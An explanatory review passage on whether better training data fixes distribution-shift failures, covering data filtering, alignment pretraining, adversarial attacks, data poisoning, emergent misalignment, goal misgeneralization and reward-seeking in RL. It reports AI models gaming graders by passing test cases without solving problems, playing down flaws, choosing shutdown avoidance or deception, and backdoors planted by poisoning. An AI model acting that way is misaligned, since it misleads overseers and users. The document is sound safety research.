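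The gap between ImageNet and the shifted sets therefore grew from 7.1 to 9 points. A likely reason is that the filter was trained only on ImageNet, so its training didn't reward keeping pairs that help only on other tasks. Shechter and Carmon saw no significant difference when they trained the scoring network on data from 22 of the benchmark's tasks, but they think better tuning could change that.

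Shechter and Carmon also set a record at the benchmark's smallest scale, but they lacked the resources to test the two larger scales. Still, small experiments are often a fair guide to which dataset is better. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models on ten different datasets and found that the losses of models with 57 million parameters generally tracked those of models with 760 million, which took 175 times as much computation to train. The smallest models, with 40 million parameters, were poor guides on two of six tests.

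### The same comparison in language models

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) varied both data and architecture, which DataComp does not do. It plotted language models' losses on general text against their losses on question-answering tests, using more than 6,000 checkpoints, or saved stages of training. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which processes text by a quite different mechanism, barely moved it, and model size had a negligible effect.

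| Model | Pretraining data | Average loss on general text | Average loss on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 421M parameters | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| Llama, 417M | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| Mamba, 421M | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| Llama, 417M | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |

All four models predict general text about equally well, but the two trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, do much better on the tests. About two thirds of the difference between the Mamba models comes from one test, MMLU, a set of exam questions. The Mamba model trained on C4, a broader web collection, does slightly better on two of the other four tests. The choice of data thus partly determines which tasks a model does well on, and an average score can hide this.

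The result is the best support for ranking data above architecture, but it has limits. The networks that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves were small and all used standard training, although they cite another group's finding that gradually deepening a network during training changes how well lower text loss translates into better test results. They also lacked matched in-distribution and out-of-distribution test sets, so their curves describe transfer to other tasks more than robustness to a shift within one task.

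### Doubts about the benchmarks

The finding that interventions rarely beat ERM depends on which shifts researchers test. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many popular benchmarks lack shifts in which a spurious feature becomes harmful. A method that makes a model ignore such features can't improve accuracy much on these benchmarks.

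Of the two classifiers from the first section, the one that uses both features is more accurate on unaltered data and with a noisier camera, which fits a rising line. If the spurious feature reverses, that classifier does worse than the one that leaves the feature out, and the line slopes down. A benchmark that tested only noisier cameras would give no reason to leave the spurious feature out.

A mixed benchmark can give the same impression. If nine tenths of its images come from the noisier camera and one tenth from the reversed group, average accuracy is 79.4 percent with the spurious feature and 75.7 percent without it, so the line still rises. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in widely used benchmarks. Their search method, OODSelect, found coherent groups of images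 on which the usual relation between ID and OOD accuracy breaks down. Because the method searches for such groups, its results show that they exist but don't show that they would be common in deployment.

Miller and colleagues had already said that not all shifts produce a linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy, and that researchers should not work only on ID accuracy. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) found real datasets where the best OOD models gave up some ID accuracy. Anyone who selects models by ID accuracy will miss these models, and a study that does so can't detect the tradeoff.

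Faulty labels can also reverse the trend. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a spurious clue to the label. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when the labels were clean, but when many labels were wrong and the networks fitted all of them, higher ID accuracy went with *lower* OOD accuracy. In a simulation with linear classifiers, adding more noisy data raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. Cleaner labels are one remedy, but keeping networks from fitting every noisy label also helped. When early stopping, stronger regularization or smaller size prevented such a fit, the two accuracies again rose together, though less closely than with clean labels.

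## Can better data fix the failures that matter for AI safety?

One hopeful argument from the results on natural shifts is that developers can train away dangerous failures, because they control the data, and broader, cleaner data improves how models behave on unfamiliar inputs. This argument isn't in Carmon's papers. It extends findings about image classifiers to language models and to agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support parts of it.

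### Removing dangerous knowledge

The clearest successes come from leaving text out. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with and without documents on biology relevant to weapons. They then tested the models on related but harmless facts. Their filter has two steps:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 biology texts.
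2. A small classifier reads the documents that contain at least two of these terms and decides which to drop.

A stricter version skips the classifier and drops every document the blocklist catches, about 8 percent of the main training text. The filtered models scored around chance when they couldn't compare the possible answers, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

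The filtered models also resisted tampering. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, and a few hundred steps of training are usually enough to undo a safeguard added after pretraining. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. Circuit breaking, an alternative safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, failed quickly even when the further training used ordinary Wikipedia articles.

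But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, which matters for agents that can search the web. Circuit breaking helped with this, so it complements filtering. None of the defences withstood further training combined with dangerous information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that anyone who can run 100 training steps would have little trouble running 10,000. They think good training text would be harder to get, since the research dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make.

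Filtering out individual tokens may work better than filtering out whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both gaps grew with model size. The filtered models kept their scores in biology and learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than the unfiltered model, although one might expect a model to need some knowledge of a subject to recognize what it should refuse.

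### Adding examples of good behaviour

Facts about a narrow subject come from a small part of the training text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on such facts for this reason, and that it works less well on tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. In earlier experiments by other groups, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than models trained with it.

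Tice, Radmard and colleagues studied such tendencies directly in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed only in their training text about AI. For two versions, they added synthetic documents, amounting to about 1 percent of the training text, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved either well or badly. They then tested the models on 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. The misaligned action would typically help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or deceive its overseers. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the questions drawn from articles, but not those in the questions drawn from textbooks.

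| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 40 to 6 percent is the best evidence here that data can improve behaviour in situations it doesn't cover. The test questions differ only mildly from the training questions, though, because the same language model wrote both sets and all of them have the same two-option format. Adding good examples helped much more than filtering, but filtering did help, so O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between knowledge and tendencies isn't absolute.

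The advantage persisted after all four models received identical instruction and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model. Even the model trained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour can make it easier to train away later. If so, the cleanest data wouldn't always produce the safest model.

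Adding the documents only in the last 1 percent of base training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. After all training, the model with late additions made misaligned choices 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the model with documents added throughout. Adding the documents lowered average performance on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points. On one of them, a test of physical common sense, the score of the model with documents added throughout fell from 66 to 55 percent.

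These models chose between two written options and never had to act. Tice and colleagues ran each condition only once, and they did not use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries answers or actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Leading labs rely heavily on RL, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain in their models. Tice and colleagues warn against treating their method as enough to make a system safe.

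### Unfamiliar wording and deliberate attacks

Language models are still sensitive to phrasing despite broad training. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) made small changes to test items for six tasks, such as changing "everyone loves dogs" to "evryone loves dogs" or "no one loves dogs". If a change altered the right answer, the model had to change its answer too. The models, which included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, did worse on fluent changes of syntax or style than on scrambled letters, and worst of all on negation. Larger models did better only on surface changes such as spelling. On some tasks, the reasoning models were less robust than ordinary ones.

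Otmakhova and colleagues also count it as a failure when a model gets the original wrong and the changed version right, so their scores measure inconsistency rather than lost accuracy. Newer models may be more consistent, but size and general training did not automatically make the tested models robust, even without an attacker.

Attacks are a harder case because the attacker chooses inputs based on the model. The linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy can't be relied on here, since the theorem behind it requires the shift to be independent of the classifier. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested several families of language models on classification tasks under different attacks. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked examples, did help.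 Larger models needed fewer of these examples but used more computation to reach the same robustness. As with robust self-training on images, data helped when combined with a training method designed to resist attacks.

Howe and colleagues also plotted the attacker's computation against the defender's and found slopes below 1 at every model size, which means that the attacker's computation rises more slowly than the defender's. If the slope were 0.5 on logarithmic axes, a defender who used 100 times as much computation would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much. But the curves for larger models shifted in the defender's favour. If that continues, Howe and colleagues expect defence to gain the advantage in the long run.

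### Why a better average can hide worse errors

Even without an attacker, a model can improve on average while its most serious errors become more common. Suppose an assistant handles 10 million requests a day, and one request in 10,000 puts it in a position to do serious damage. New training data cuts its error rate on ordinary requests from 1 to 0.5 percent but raises its error rate on the dangerous ones from 10 to 20 percent.

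| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Expected ordinary errors per day | 99,990 | 49,995 |
| Expected serious errors per day | 100 | 200 |

A test of 10,000 randomly chosen requests would contain about one dangerous request, far too few to reveal the change. Even if the new data also halved the serious errors, the assistant would still make 50 of them a day. Developers can write tests for dangerous situations, as Tice and colleagues did, but only for situations that someone has thought of.

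### How much control do developers have?

Developers choose the training documents, but nobody can read hundreds of billions of tokens, and a small amount of bad text can do a lot of harm. In *data poisoning*, someone plants documents in the training data to give the model a hidden flaw. Souly and others reported in 2025 that about 250 planted documents were enough to do this in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number hardly depended on model size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The extra clean data therefore did little to dilute the poison. The planted flaw was simple, making the model produce gibberish in response to a particular phrase, so the experiment doesn't show that subtler flaws are as easy to plant.

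Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier worked well as a filter if they set it to remove more text and then trained the language model for longer. That helps when the text to remove is about a recognizable subject such as medicine, but a poisoned document need not belong to any subject that a filter looks for.

Harm can also come from data that developers choose themselves. In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. Betley and others discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that were not disclosed to the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20 percent of the time. Some of these answers recommended violence or said that AI should rule over people. The effect disappeared when the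 user in the training data asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was just as flawed in both cases, so a filter that checked only for flawed code could not have distinguished the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

This finding also suggests a remedy called *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction to the training examples asking for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks. Tice and colleagues describe this as one of the best defences against emergent misalignment. Their own method, pretraining on text about well-behaved AI, did not prevent it.

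O'Brien and colleagues were similarly disappointed when they added documents containing false biology, hoping to confuse their models further. The filtered models often scored higher on the dangerous subject afterwards, which shows that choosing a model's training data does not guarantee control over what it learns. The researchers suspect that the false documents taught the models enough biological language to guess answers from superficial clues.

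### Competent models with the wrong goal

*Goal misgeneralization* is a failure in which a model keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal that its developers didn't intend. Langosco and others demonstrated it in 2022 with an agent that learned to play a video game. In training, the coin it had to collect was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

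"Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the agent the same reward throughout training, much as a spurious feature can predict the label in every training example. Levels with the coin elsewhere help separate the two goals. But developers have to realize that the goals need separating, and a test that measured only how well the agent avoided obstacles would have missed the problem.

A language model might similarly learn to give whatever answers its grader scores highly. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from the nonprofit AI safety lab Redwood Research, describes current models that write code to pass particular test cases without solving the problem, train on test data or play down problems with their work. Redwood calls the underlying family of motives "fitness-seeking", which includes the narrower *reward-seeking*, where a model aims at the reward itself.

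*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how training can strengthen a trait that nobody meant to reward. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

change in the trait's share = Cov(w, z) / average of w.

Here z is 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 otherwise, and w is the factor by which training multiplies an answer's share before the shares are rescaled to add up to 1. The covariance, Cov, is positive if answers with the trait tend to have a higher w.

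Suppose 1 percent of a model's answers are written to please the grader. These answers earn a reward 80 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for other answers, and training makes answers more common in proportion to their reward. The covariance is 0.00198 and the average of w is 0.602, so the share of answers written to please the grader rises by 0.33 points in the first round, to 1.33 percent. It passes 50 percent after 16 rounds. If no answers have the trait at the start, the share stays at zero.

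The same thing happens in the paper's own simulation, where the reward depends only on an answer's quality but a separate trait that correlates with quality spreads anyway. In RL, then, developers choose the tasks and the grader, but the model produces the answers it trains on. Filtering documents gives developers only indirect control over those answers.

The variety of the tasks may matter too, and here the lesson from image classifiers could be misleading. *Physics of RL*, a toy model of RL, led to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, reward-seeking still took over when training was varied enough, even if it was made rarer at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and coauthors at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that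 make traits more or less common in RL. Researchers can use it to test such hypotheses quantitatively.

A simple count makes the hypothesis about variety plausible. If a model's 10,000 practice attempts are split evenly across 10 environments, it has 1,000 attempts to learn each environment's own skill. With 1,000 environments, it has only 10 attempts for each. In both cases, it can use all 10,000 attempts to practise working out what the grader rewards.

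Reward-seeking works in every environment, but a model can also practise following the user's instructions honestly in all of them. Variety should therefore favour both strategies, provided that graders reward honest instruction-following as reliably as reward-seeking. Whether varied training is safe would then depend on how often a dishonest answer scores better than an honest one.

The evidence from real models is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers at Apollo and OpenAI tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before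 and after RL, and did not find the effect. One run at one company and one small replication can't establish how common reward-seeking is.

RL can also spread good traits. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding truthfulness and openness to correction in realistic situations improved behaviour on many other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model, after only 100 training steps. The gains carried over to subjects outside the training data and to prompts that pushed the model to adopt a harmful persona. The effect was much weaker on other models. Samyani and Jozdien think their synthetic data may not have been good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

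### Researchers who expect a fix and researchers who doubt it

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, is among those who think the problem may be manageable. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives his four-step best guess at how to stop an AI from going rogue on "dangerous inputs", meaning situations where it could succeed. The first step is to make the AI follow instructions reliably on safe inputs. The plan therefore depends on good behaviour carrying over from situations developers can test safely to situations they can't.

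Apollo Research is more doubtful about relying on such tests. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), it writes that tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". It leaves open whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail. An AI that can tell safe inputs from dangerous ones could behave well on the safe inputs and badly on the dangerous ones, and more safe examples alone would not correct that. Carlsmith's best reply is that developers can study how behaviour carries over before anything is at stake, and the results on textbook questions and on beneficial traits suggest that at least some good behaviour carries over.

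Another hopeful reply is to give a model good tendencies before RL begins, which is the approach of Geodesic, the research group behind the alignment-pretraining experiment. Its toy model of RL illustrates "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a trait that is common at the start has an advantage. In the calculation above, if pleasing the grader starts out in 0.01 percent of answers instead of 1 percent, it takes 33 rounds instead of 16 to appear in more than half of them. The hundredfold reduction roughly doubles the time, but it doesn't change the outcome as long as those answers keep earning more reward.

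Developers would therefore also have to fix what the grader rewards, or stop the model from learning a general motive from its shortcuts. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests the second may be possible. It says such motives are "far from certain" to arise, because inoculation prompting can let a model with good motives score nearly as well in training as one that cares only about its score.
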